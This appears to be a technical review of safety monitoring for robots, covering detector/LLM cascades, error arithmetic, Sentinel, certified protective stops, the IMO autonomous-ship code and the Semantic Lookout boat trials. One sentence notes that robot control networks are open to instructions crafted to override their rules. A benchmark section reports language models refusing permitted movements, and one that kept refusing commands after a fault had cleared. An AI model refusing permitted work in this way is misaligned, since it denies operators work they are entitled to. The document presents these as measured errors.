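The "temperature" $T$ changes how confident the model appears without changing its choice. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the options receive probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$, the first option still ranks first but drops to 51 percent, so a robot that, for example, acts only above 60 percent would no longer act on it.

This method suits AESOP's numbered list of fallbacks and would remove the wait for written tokens. Song and colleagues tested the effect of delay by artificially delaying decisions. Their results show how valuable a quick answer can be, provided it is as good as a slow one.

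Quick answers are often worse because the model has no chance to reason in writing. In the FORTRESS comparison, GPT-4o gave a bare yes or no in about half a second, while o3-mini reasoned first and took 3.2 seconds. o3-mini's balanced accuracy was 7 points higher for the boat, 22 for the vehicle and 23 for ANYmal. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap, but GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on AESOP's air-taxi scenes.

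Limiting the length of the reasoning is a compromise between these two. Training the model to reason briefly works better than cutting its reasoning off partway, because a cutoff may leave the robot without an answer. Baumann and colleagues combined such training with compression to make their robot's queries about four times as fast. However, shorter reasoning can cover fewer objects and fewer doubts, which probably matters most in crowded scenes.

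### Could one fast model replace the pair?

The best argument for a single model is that AESOP's language model never receives the scenes its detector misses. A model that checked every scene would have no such gap, and engineers wouldn't have to maintain a cache of normal scenes or tune a threshold. Robotics is already moving towards single models for ordinary control. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe networks that combine vision, language and movement as an increasingly dominant design for general-purpose robots. Some of these networks output movements as tokens, but others produce them in a single pass.

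Speed alone doesn't make these networks good at judging rare dangers. Most of them learn to move by imitating demonstrations, few of which include dangers such as a burning landing pad. Their earlier training on text and images may help, but a network that outputs movements directly can do so without working out whether the scene is safe. Li and colleagues also point out that these networks inherit weaknesses of language models, such as vulnerability to instructions crafted to make a model ignore its rules. A separate monitor would be a useful check on such a network, but a correct warning could come too late when a robot has only milliseconds to react.

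If the observer starts a new check every 0.5 seconds and each takes 0.5 seconds, a hazard that appears just after one check begins can go unreported for a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres. AESOP's detector took about 0.05 seconds per check and could run at every control step. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. At two answers per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce 72 false alarms an hour, and the observer's measured rate was 47 times higher.

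None of the faster systems above works alone. The observer needs a fail-safe system to take over. Song and colleagues' scorer relies on a larger planner and on a simple controller that acts while a decision is pending. FORTRESS needs a monitor to raise the alarm.

Faster models are more likely to replace the fast detector than the planner. On a harbour boat or a slow delivery robot, a model that answers twice a second could replace the detector if the model's false-alarm rate were low enough. The planner would still have to allow for the half-second delay, but this would restrict it much less than a longer one. With AESOP's hardware settings, cutting the delay $K$ from 4.3 to 0.5 seconds would give the drone 9.5 seconds to reach a landing site instead of 5.7.

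Engineers may not use the extra speed to shorten the wait, though. A model that writes ten times as fast can answer in a tenth of the time or do ten times as much reasoning in the same time. The cloud models measured since 2024 have improved their answers more than their response times, which suggests that developers have mostly preferred better answers. If longer reasoning keeps improving judgements about danger, the most accurate model available will probably remain too slow to query at every control step, and a fast drone or car will still need something quicker to decide when to call it.

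## How do the errors of the two components combine?

AESOP's two components form a cascade, in which the slow reasoner runs only after the fast detector raises an alarm. The robot handles a hazard only if the detector flags it ($D$), the reasoner judges it correctly ($J$) and the answer arrives in time ($T$):

$$P(\text{handled}) = P(D) \times P(J \mid D) \times P(T \mid D, J)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so $P(J \mid D)$ is the chance of a correct judgement on a hazard that the detector has flagged.

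### A chain of three probabilities

Published rates can illustrate the calculation. The Mistral detector caught 95 percent of the anomalies in the driving simulator, and GPT-4 with chain of thought caught 89 percent of the dangers on the air-taxi scenes. Assume also that 95 percent of answers arrive in time, as they would if an engineer set $K$ at the 95th percentile of the delays in service. If the three stages fail independently, the robot handles

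$$0.95 \times 0.89 \times 0.95 \approx 0.80$$

of the hazards. One hazard in five goes unhandled, although no single stage fails more than 11 percent of the time. To handle 99 percent of hazards, three equally reliable stages would each have to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time.

The 80 percent figure combines one test on simulated roads, another on written descriptions of flights, and an assumption about timing, so it is not an estimate for any real system. Sinha and colleagues instead flew their quadrotor with MPNet and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which caught 69 and 82 percent in the same two tests. With those rates, the product drops to 54 percent.

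The assumption of independence affects the result less than the choice of rates does. The three stages fail on 5, 11 and 5 percent of hazards. If no two stages fail on the same hazard, the robot fails on 21 percent of hazards and handles 79 percent. If the failures overlap as much as possible, it fails on 11 percent and handles 89 percent. Any other pattern of dependence gives a result between these two, provided all three rates describe the same set of hazards.

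The chain also omits the choice of fallback, because the air-taxi test counted any fallback as correct. But a preset fallback could handle some of the hazards for which the reasoner answers too late. If the preset is safe in nine alarms out of ten, the robot handles about 85 percent of hazards instead of 80. A preset doesn't help with hazards the detector misses, because the timer starts only after an alarm.

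### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

If the detector misses a burning landing pad, the software never calls the language model, so a better model would make no difference to that flight. If the detector flags a harmless keyboard, the language model can dismiss the alarm, and the drone loses a few seconds.

Running the two components in sequence reduces false alarms but increases misses. Mistral, as the detector, flagged 5 percent of normal driving images, and GPT-4 with chain of thought chose a needless fallback for 10 percent of harmless anomalies. If GPT-4 had the same error rate on normal scenes flagged by mistake, 0.5 percent of normal scenes would end in a needless fallback.

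This is a reason to make the detector sensitive and let the language model judge the extra alarms. But even a detector that caught every hazard would raise the 80 percent in the example only to 85, because the language model would still misjudge some hazards and answer late on others.

Extra alarms can also delay the detection of real hazards, because AESOP's published algorithm doesn't check the detector while the robot waits for an answer. With one false alarm a minute and an average wait of 3.1 seconds, the algorithm would not be checking the detector about 5 percent of the time. A hazard that appeared during the wait would often still be in view afterwards, so the detector could flag it up to a few seconds late.

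### What a 5 percent false-alarm rate means for a flight

At 20 frames per second, a threshold that flags 5 percent of normal frames would flag one normal frame per second on average if the frames were independent. The drone would wait 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo to dismiss each false alarm, then fly normally for about a second before the next one, so it would spend about three-quarters of the flight waiting.

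Real frames aren't independent, since a drone flying at 1 m/s moves only 5 centimetres between them. An object that makes one frame look unusual will probably do the same to the next few dozen, so false alarms come in clusters. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent per frame produces 1,200 false alarms in a 20-minute flight. With the same rate, they might be scattered over the whole flight, which would make the drone nearly useless, or they might all come from one minute above an unfamiliar garden.

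Engineers would learn more from rates per mission, such as how many separate alarms a normal flight produces (counting a run of flagged frames as one) and how much of the flight the drone spends waiting. The share of normal flights that end in a needless fallback is probably the most useful, since it measures how many deliveries the monitor prevents.

Rates per mission also show what fraction of fallbacks are justified. Suppose that one flight in 1,000 meets a real hazard and that 5 percent of normal flights have one false alarm, which is about 50 false alarms in 1,000 flights. If the language model dismisses nine in ten of these, about five flights still end in needless fallbacks. With the detection and judgement rates from the example, only about one fallback in seven is a response to a real hazard, because real hazards are so rare.

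It is possible to limit false alarms for a whole run instead of a frame. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, do this for Sentinel, the robot-arm monitor that compares successive plans. They add up the disagreements over the run:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}_i$$

Here $\hat{D}_i$ measures how much the plans at steps $i$ and $i+1$ disagree about the period they share, and $j$ is the number of comparisons so far. Since $\hat{D}_i$ is never negative, the total never falls. If the total is below the threshold at the end of a run, it was below the threshold throughout, so an engineer can calibrate on the final totals alone. With 50 successful runs, setting the threshold at the 49th-smallest final total limits the chance of any false alarm in a new run under the same conditions to 5 percent, on average over possible sets of calibration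 runs.

Each simulated task had 50 calibration runs, but the real robot had only ten. The lowest limit that ten runs can guarantee is one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

A running total of disagreements also suits a robot arm with a time limit better than a drone whose flights vary in length. On a flight twice as long as the calibration flights, ordinary disagreements would add up to about twice the usual total and could set off the alarm by themselves.

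### When both components read the same wrong label

AESOP's fast detector and slow reasoner both use text from the object detector OWL-ViT as input, so one wrong label can cause errors in both. Suppose OWL-ViT labels the flames on a landing pad "orange tarpaulin on the red box". If the drone's past recordings include tarpaulins on boxes, the fast detector raises no alarm. If they don't, it probably raises one, but the language model then receives the same wrong label and may classify the tarpaulin as safe to land on.

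A shared label also makes false alarms harder to correct. In the driving simulator, OWL-ViT often labeled ordinary stop signs as pictures of stop signs. If the fast detector flags a sign because of that label, the language model receives the same label and cannot determine that the sign is real. It may then choose a needless fallback, or it may conclude that the car can ignore the picture, in which case the car could drive through a real stop sign.

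The 80 percent in the example excludes these errors because both tests behind it used correct descriptions. If OWL-ViT described one hazard in ten so badly that neither component could recognise it, and the other rates held for the rest, the robot would handle 72 percent of hazards. Using a better language model in either component would not help with the badly described hazards.

Engineers could send the slow reasoner the camera image instead of the labels. In the driving tests, GPT-4V with chain of thought worked directly from the images and caught 89 percent of the anomalies, with false alarms on 10 percent of normal images. Sinha and colleagues tested it as a detector, not as a judge of alarms, but the result suggests that a model can often recognise an anomaly without the labels. The fast detector would still depend on the labels, however, and a cascade would call the slow reasoner only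 after the fast detector raised an alarm.

Separate inputs don't help if the camera itself is faulty. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a camera producing blurred images and a worn sensor mounting increasing vibration. Either fault would affect both the labels and the image sent to the language model.

All three stages can fail together in crowded scenes, even when every label is correct, because MPNet tends to become less accurate and the language model has more objects to assess before it can answer. Average performance over many scenes could therefore look acceptable even if the robot did badly on busy streets, where it has the most to avoid.

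### Repeated alarms and learning from verdicts

Sinha and colleagues propose learning from the language model's verdicts to avoid repeated queries about a harmless object, but they don't specify a method. The simplest would be to add the scene's vector to the cache of normal recordings.

The earlier example with two-number vectors shows how this could go wrong. The cache held $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the threshold was −0.80. The observation $(-0.6, 0.8)$ scored −0.28 and set off the alarm. Suppose this observation shows smoke on a landing pad and the language model wrongly calls it harmless. Once its vector is in the cache, the same scene matches it perfectly, scores −1 and passes as normal. Any scene with a similarity of at least 0.80 to it also passes, which might include thicker smoke or open flames.

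If the software then recalculates the threshold, the detector becomes even more lenient. The smoke's closest match among the other three vectors has a similarity of only 0.28, so its score is −0.28, which is the highest of the four and becomes the new threshold.

| State of the detector | Directions it accepts as normal |
|---|---|
| Before the verdict | 127 of 360 degrees |
| Smoke in the cache, old threshold | 201 of 360 degrees |
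| Smoke in the cache, new threshold | 274 of 360 degrees |

One entry in a cache of thousands would hardly move the 95th percentile, but many isolated entries could. A robot that learns from every dismissed alarm would collect such entries, because it queries the language model only about scenes unlike the rest of the cache.

If the detector didn't learn from the language model's answers, a drone that returned to the smoking pad would probably raise another alarm. The model might repeat its mistake, but it might also get a clearer description, or a newer version of the model might answer. Once the smoke is cached as safe, the drone stops querying the model about it, so the mistake goes uncorrected. If a fleet shares one cache, a single mistake stops every drone from raising an alarm about similar smoke.

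Such mistakes would also be hard to find. Suppose a fleet raises 1,000 alarms, ten of them about real dangers, and the language model has the error rates of GPT-4 with chain of thought. The model would add about 891 harmless scenes and one dangerous scene to the cache. An engineer who checked 50 entries at random would probably not come across the dangerous one.

The software could avoid most of this damage by storing verdicts separately from the normal recordings and leaving the threshold unchanged. It could delete each verdict after a few minutes, or once the object has left the camera's view. This would still prevent most repeated queries about the keyboard, since they would come within seconds of each other. The software could also match verdicts to objects by the object detector's exact phrase instead of the vector, so that a verdict on "keyboard on the ground" would not apply to "keyboard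 on the red box".

### What if either component can raise the alarm?

In a parallel arrangement, both components monitor the robot and either one can raise the alarm. A hazard goes unnoticed only if both miss it, but a mistake by either one causes a false alarm. Using the detection and false-alarm rates from the cascade example, and assuming independent errors and no delays, the two arrangements compare as follows:

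| Arrangement | Hazards caught | False alarms on harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 85% | 0.5% |
| Parallel | 99% | 14.5% |

Sentinel is a parallel monitor for robot arms controlled by a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. In most of the tests, each plan had 16 movements, 12 of which overlapped with the next plan.

Two plans can differ without anything being wrong, because a task may have several good solutions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. Sentinel's fast check, STAC, therefore samples a batch of 32 or 256 possible plans each time, depending on the task. It measures how much the distribution of plans has changed since the previous batch instead of comparing single plans.

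The VLM covers cases where the robot behaves consistently but makes no progress. It receives the video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Agia and colleagues prompted it to write its own questions about what the robot and the objects are doing, answer them, and then judge whether the robot will finish in time. They queried it twice per run.

In one simulated task, two robot arms had to cover a box with a blanket. The box was in positions absent from the policy's training data, and the robot tended to release the blanket before reaching the box. STAC caught only 12 percent of the failures in this task. In another task, the arms had to close a box with three lids. The table gives the share of failed runs each monitor caught, followed by its false-alarm rate on successful runs.

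| Task and type of failure | STAC | VLM | Sentinel (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket, no progress | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% |
| Lids, no progress | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |
| Lids, erratic movement | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
| Real robot pushing a chair | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

Across the two sets of no-progress failures, STAC caught 44 percent and Sentinel caught 93 percent. On the blanket task, a cascade of the same monitors that ran the VLM only after an alarm from STAC could have caught at most 12 percent of the failures. The real-robot figures come from only ten failed and ten successful runs, so a different result in one run would change the corresponding rate by 10 percentage points.

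The combined results are close to what independent errors would produce. With independent errors, Sentinel would catch 87 percent of failures in the blanket task and raise false alarms on 14 percent of successful runs. For the no-progress failures with the lids, the figures would be 96 and 14 percent, which match the measurements. One likely reason is that STAC works from planned movements and the VLM works from video, so they share few sources of error. AESOP's components would gain less from running in parallel because both read the same labels. Two components that each miss 10 percent of hazards would together miss 1 percent if their misses were independent, but 10 percent if the same wrong labels caused all the misses.

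A parallel monitor is also vulnerable to one bad component. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o raised false alarms on 95 percent of the successful blanket runs, which would have made Sentinel useless on that task. A cascade would have limited those false alarms to the 7 percent of successful runs that STAC flagged.

The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the blanket task instead and took a majority vote over three versions of the prompt. The vote reduced Sentinel's false-alarm rate from 20 to 11 percent. They used GPT-4o for the lids, where it did better than Claude. They appear to have chosen the models using the same test runs they report, so the combined rates may be somewhat better than they would be on new runs.

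Agia and colleagues let either monitor raise the alarm for several reasons. They had no examples of failures for learning how to weight the monitors, and weights that worked for known failures might not work for new ones. The monitors also run at different speeds, and letting either one raise the alarm means that a late reply from the cloud doesn't delay STAC. In his thesis, Agia lists the possible increase in false alarms as a limitation and suggests looking for better ways to combine the monitors.

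The scores don't measure whether the VLM would have replied in time. On the no-progress failures with the lids, GPT-4o's alarms came about 22 seconds into a task with a 24-second limit. The researchers scored recorded runs, and GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, so on a live robot many of these alarms would probably have come after the time limit. Such a delay does little harm with a misplaced blanket, but if a drone is descending towards a burning pad, the reply has to arrive before it lands.

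A drone could keep AESOP's cascade and also query the language model at regular intervals when no alarm is pending. The extra queries could catch hazards that the fast detector misses, if those hazards stay in view long enough. In the example, this would raise the share of hazards handled from 80 percent to at most 85 percent. A perfect detector would have the same ceiling, because in both cases the language model would still have to judge every hazard and answer in time.

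## Where do human operators and certified safety stops fit in?

A fast detector paired with a slow language model will mishandle some hazards, however well engineers tune them. A simple protective stop and a human operator can each catch some of these errors. The stop reacts within milliseconds but can't interpret a scene. The operator can interpret almost any scene but needs tens of seconds to take control.

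| Layer | Typical reaction time | Decisions that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop | Milliseconds | Whether a measurement has crossed a fixed limit |
| Planner | One control step | Which path keeps the fallbacks within reach |
| Slow reasoner | Seconds | What an unfamiliar scene means, and which listed response fits it |
| Human operator | 20 seconds or more | Whether to resume, change the mission or do something that isn't on the list |

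The time available determines most of these assignments. When a person steps in front of a moving robot arm, there is no time to reason, but a distance measurement is enough to show that the arm should stop. Recognizing that a flag warns of divers below the surface takes more than a distance measurement, so that decision has to wait for a language model or a person.

The layers can also interfere with each other. If a ground robot is following one of AESOP's recovery plans and its protective stop halts it because someone is within half a metre, the robot may never reach its recovery region. The planner should therefore include the stop's limits in its own constraints and avoid paths likely to trigger the stop.

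### A stop that needs no interpretation

A certified stop is one that an independent assessor has checked against a published standard. ISO 13849-1 grades the safety-related parts of machine controls from level a to level e. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard's Category 3 also requires that no single fault can disable the protection.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built a prototype aimed at level d and Category 3 for robots that share a workspace with people. They used a language model only at the design stage, to help turn the text of the standard into a condition that software can check:

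$$d(t) \ge v_{\max} \cdot T_{\text{stop}} + d_{\text{offset}}$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance between the person and the robot, $v_{\max}$ is the highest speed at which they could approach each other, and $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the time from taking a camera image to sending the stop signal. The margin $d_{\text{offset}}$ is 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. Engineers still have to verify the condition. Once the robot is running, fixed code checks it without using the language model.

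Suppose a person and a robot could approach each other at 2 m/s and the robot brakes within 0.2 metres. With a response time of 58 milliseconds, the longest the researchers measured, the robot must stop when someone comes within 0.42 metres. With a response time of 4.3 seconds, AESOP's bound for GPT-3.5 Turbo, that distance would be 8.9 metres, and the robot would have to stop whenever anyone entered the room.

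Two identical small computers run the check in parallel. On each, a small neural network finds people in the camera image, and ordinary code works out how far away they are. The robot slows down if someone enters a warning zone and stops if they come closer. Each computer also monitors the other's supply voltage and regular "heartbeat" messages.

Over 10,000 cycles in three workplace scenes, the average response time was 35 to 40 milliseconds. The slowest observed response took 58 milliseconds, but this is not a proven upper limit. This figure also excludes braking, which the distance margin covers.

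The researchers then deliberately caused faults. The system detected a stalled neural-network processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. Restarting a computer took about 40 seconds, during which the other one kept monitoring. Detecting a sensor fault took 2 seconds, because the researchers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person moving at 2 m/s covers 4 metres in that time. The other computer should still provide protection, but if dust or glare degraded both computers' images, the robot might not stop in time.

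These tests measured how quickly the system reacts but not how often its neural network overlooks a person, and an assessor would need to know both. The researchers don't claim certification. They also tried finding objects that don't belong in the workspace and recognising abnormal human behaviour, which both require more interpretation. The average AUC was 0.68 for the objects and 0.75 for the behaviour, where guessing gives 0.5. A detector with scores that low would cause many false stops or miss many anomalies. The researchers ran both tasks on a separate workstation, outside the safety loop.

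### Why fixed limits stay out of the language model

The humanoid benchmark by Bajrami and colleagues includes numerical rules drawn from the robot standard ISO 10218-2, and ordinary code can enforce these. Code can't easily enforce a rule such as "do not hand the tool blade-first", which depends on what the object is and how people hold it. Such rules are why the researchers use a language model.

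Even the fastest model in the benchmark typically took more than a second per command, which is too slow for a protective stop. But a faster model would still have had several problems.

A change that fixes some errors can make others worse. When the researchers kept only the last 20 messages of the conversation and a summary of the rest, all three cloud models made 42 to 57 percent fewer procedural errors, such as skipping a sensor check or refusing a permitted movement. But GPT-4o-mini's rule violations rose from 19 to 36 over five sessions of 100 commands each. The shortened history no longer included the early commands in which the model had established a pattern of checking every sensor.

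A model can also act on outdated information. When given the full history, GPT-4o-mini sometimes kept refusing commands for up to eight turns after a disconnected camera came back online, because it still treated the camera as disconnected.

The models were also bad at applying partial restrictions. Each session had 17 commands that the robot should have carried out at 30 percent speed because someone was nearby. With the full history, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules but chose this response in only 1.8 of the 17 cases on average. One line of code that picks the smaller of the requested speed and 30 percent would get all 17 right.

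Gemini's record of 500 commands without a violation is also weak evidence of safety. If the commands were independent, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent. At one command a minute, that rate would produce a violation about every three hours. Not every violation is dangerous, but level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

Moving a rule into code doesn't remove every error. In three of the cloud models' 61 violations, the measured distance satisfied the rule but the true distance didn't, because the simulated sensor could be wrong by 0.1 metres. A simple monitor would make the same mistake unless engineers added a margin.

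Bajrami and colleagues recommend that fixed code enforce the hard limits and the speed cap, and that a separate watchdog interrupt a model that keeps calling tools without finishing. The models ranked in the same order in a preliminary physics simulation as they did on the text commands. But on the real humanoid, they report only one check, in which the robot held still after someone disconnected its camera.

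### How long a person needs

An operator taking over a vessel from shore has to notice the alarm, work out what is happening and start steering. Christensen and colleagues cite several studies of how long this takes. Experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels suggest that it takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A survey by Wróbel and colleagues (2025) suggests that it can take minutes on conventional merchant ships, including the time to walk to the controls. Veitch and colleagues (2024) found that operators did worse when supervising three vessels instead of one, and that having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 materially affected how well they took over.

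AESOP's real quadrotor planned to be in its recovery region about 10 seconds after an alarm. An operator who needed 20 seconds to respond could decide only what the quadrotor did after it got there, so the robot needs a response of its own until the operator answers.

False alarms limit how many vessels one person can supervise. Christensen and colleagues tested a version of AESOP's detector on images from ships. GPT-4o described each image in one sentence, and the software compared the sentence's embedding with those of 1,000 normal images. The detector raised an alarm on about 4 percent of normal images. It caught all ten anomalies, which the researchers had made by editing normal images to show things like a dock on fire, but with only ten, the true detection rate could be as low as about 70 percent.

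Each check took one to two seconds because it included a call to a cloud model. With ten ferries, a 4 percent rate would mean 12 to 24 flagged images a minute on average. Many would belong to the same alarm, but an operator who needed 20 seconds per alarm could handle at most three a minute.

### What the code for autonomous ships requires

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, covers this handover in its safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code. The 2024 draft that Christensen and colleagues used required a vessel's systems to detect whether they were still within their operational design domain, the conditions they were designed for. A ship that left this domain had to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the crew and the operator. A person had to be able to override the navigation system at any time and take control immediately.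 The system could not change the voyage plan without approval.

A detector like AESOP's doesn't quite match the first requirement, because it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than departures from the design domain. A diver's flag in a harbour may be inside the domain but still unfamiliar, like the rare European traffic signs that Hodge and colleagues describe. A check of location, weather and visibility would miss the flag, so the vessel also needs an anomaly detector.

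IMO (2026) announced on 21 May 2026 that it had adopted the Code. The Code applies to large cargo ships in international trade, took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary for at least two years. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and plans to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest date for mandatory rules, but Cyprus Mail reports that work on them will still be under way that year.

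The final draft of February 2026 mostly set goals and left the technical means open. The Maritime Executive reports that the draft required fallback operations for "reasonably foreseeable degraded states". Unlike an engine failure, many semantic anomalies are not easy to foresee.

People still have a role when a ship steers itself. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* says the Code essentially requires designers to consider remote operations centres for autonomous functions as well as remotely controlled ones. Baird Maritime's *IMO finalises new safety code for autonomous ships* reports that the draft also had separate chapters on managing alerts and on remote operations.

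The details of how people and automation should work together are still undecided. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that delegates wanted effective human oversight in every mode of operation. But the committee deferred a proposal on human-automation interaction to a trial period after adoption, when it will also develop guidance on training remote crews.

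### How Semantic Lookout chooses a manoeuvre

In Semantic Lookout, a vision-language model picks one of several numbered paths for a small vessel. Christensen and colleagues built it to keep a vessel safe between the alarm and the human takeover, and tested it on milliAmpere1, a five-metre research boat. The Code doesn't apply to a boat that small, but the researchers used its 2024 draft to guide the design.

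When an alarm sounds, the software takes one image from the forward camera, and a neural network marks which pixels show water. The software keeps only straight paths from the bow that lie entirely on water and stay at least 40 pixels from anything else. It then selects up to 15 well-spaced paths and fixes them to positions in the harbour, so they stay in place if the boat drifts while the model is working.

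The pixel margin is a rough safeguard, because 40 pixels correspond to a much shorter distance near the boat than far away. It also can't protect a diver, since the water above a diver looks like any other water. The vision-language model has to recognise the flag and choose a path away from it.

If the model answers 0, the boat holds its position. It also does so if the model times out or gives an unreadable answer, or if no path passes the water check, and in these cases the software notifies the operator. Otherwise, the boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot (about half a metre per second) until the operator takes over or the alarm clears. The model also writes up to 15 words each on the scene, what it implies and what the boat should do, and the operator can read these notes on a screen.

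Unlike AESOP, Semantic Lookout has no option to continue the task, because the draft requires a human handover. The model therefore can't dismiss a false alarm, so the boat stays in its fallback state and the slow reasoner doesn't reduce the number of alarms that reach the operator.

The operator can intervene with a joystick at any moment. The software combines the two commands as

$$\tau_d = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_m + (0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\,\tau_h$$

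where $\tau_m$ is the automatic command, $\tau_h$ is the joystick command and $\alpha$ rises gradually from 0 to 1 while the operator is steering. Suppose the automatic system commands full thrust ahead and the operator commands full thrust astern. At first, the boat still gets half thrust ahead. The commands cancel out when $\alpha$ reaches one third, and the operator has sole control only at the end of the transition. At 1 knot the automatic command should be gentle, so a firm push on the joystick would probably outweigh it sooner. But the operator's control is partial at first, which an assessor might not accept as taking control "immediately".

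### Agreement with human judgement on 40 scenes

Christensen and colleagues used ten harbour scenes for each of four hazards: a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but the researchers used an image-editing model to add the fires and signs to real photographs.

The researchers first tested how well each model understood the scenes, using GPT-5 to grade the written answers against human descriptions. Half of the score was for recognising the hazard, and the rest was for stating its implications and a sensible response. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.866 and took 59 seconds on average. GPT-4.1 scored 0.830 in 5.7 seconds and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 0.833 in 7.1 seconds, both about 96 percent of the slower model's score. Claude Sonnet 4 answered in 4.5 seconds but scored only 0.507. Using GPT-5 as the grader could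 favour OpenAI's models, although it wasn't told which company's model had written each answer.

The weakest answers were mostly about small, inconspicuous hazards. Sixty-four percent of the answers about diver's flags fell in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 1 percent of those about fires. Some of these poor answers still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, which is reasonable advice in almost any harbour. An operator who read only the advice might not notice that the model had missed the flag.

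The researchers then tested how well the models chose a path, comparing them with fixed rules that did not depend on what the scene meant. At least 11 people judged each scene, marking every path they found acceptable and the one they thought best. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of them marked it acceptable, and up to three paths could count as best. Each model answered three times, and the boat held its position if no two answers agreed.

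| Method | Acceptable choice | Best choice | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 27 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 16.1 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 6.7 s |
| GPT-4o | 22 of 40 | 17 of 40 | 5.8 s |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 | None |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 | None |

The best model made an acceptable choice in seven more scenes than the best fixed rule in the table. That lead is uncertain because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (52 to 80 percent for the model, 35 to 65 percent for the rule). The model was also the best of about 20 model settings on the same 40 scenes, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

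Models that answered in under 10 seconds had a smaller lead. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning picked one of the best paths in 16 scenes, one more than a boat that always held its position. The fast models kept most of the ability to describe a hazard but less of the advantage in choosing a response. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may narrow the gap.

Averages over all 40 scenes may understate the model's value, since stopping is often fine and the model matters mainly when it isn't, such as near a fire. The researchers simulated the choices of GPT-5 with low reasoning effort on the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the boat was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire, while a boat that kept its course was 4.3 metres closer. But the boat gained 19.5 metres in one scene and an average of only 1.7 metres in the other nine. A boat that held its position would have done nearly as well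 in most of those nine.

### Five runs on the water

Christensen and colleagues also ran the system five times on the real boat, with a diver's flag on a buoy as the hazard. They raised the alarm by hand, so the runs didn't test the detector. The boat started from rest. They used GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort because it interpreted diver's flags well, and its responses took about 30 seconds.

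In the run described in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path along the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. In all five runs, the boat carried out the manoeuvre, and a person took over by joystick and docked it safely. Three of the five participants had never driven a boat.

A 30-second answer is too slow for Semantic Lookout's job. An operator who needed 20 seconds to take control could have done so before the model had chosen a path. The boat was standing still, but at its normal speed of 2 knots it would have travelled about 31 metres in those 30 seconds. A model that answered in 7 seconds would give the boat something useful to do for the 13 seconds before the operator took over. On a merchant ship, where a takeover might take minutes, even the slower model could help.

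The runs also don't show how quickly people can take over. The participants knew they would have to take control, and under the test protocol they came to the controls only after the model had decided and the boat had begun to move. An operator supervising ten ferries would have to notice the alarm first.

All the participants said they preferred the system to having no guidance, but they found the model's explanations too long to read while acting, despite the 15-word limits. Under time pressure, they often overlooked the marker showing where the anomaly had appeared and the timer showing how long ago. Those who concentrated on the camera view tended to miss the boat's predicted path, which was on a separate map, and asked for it to be shown on the camera image instead.
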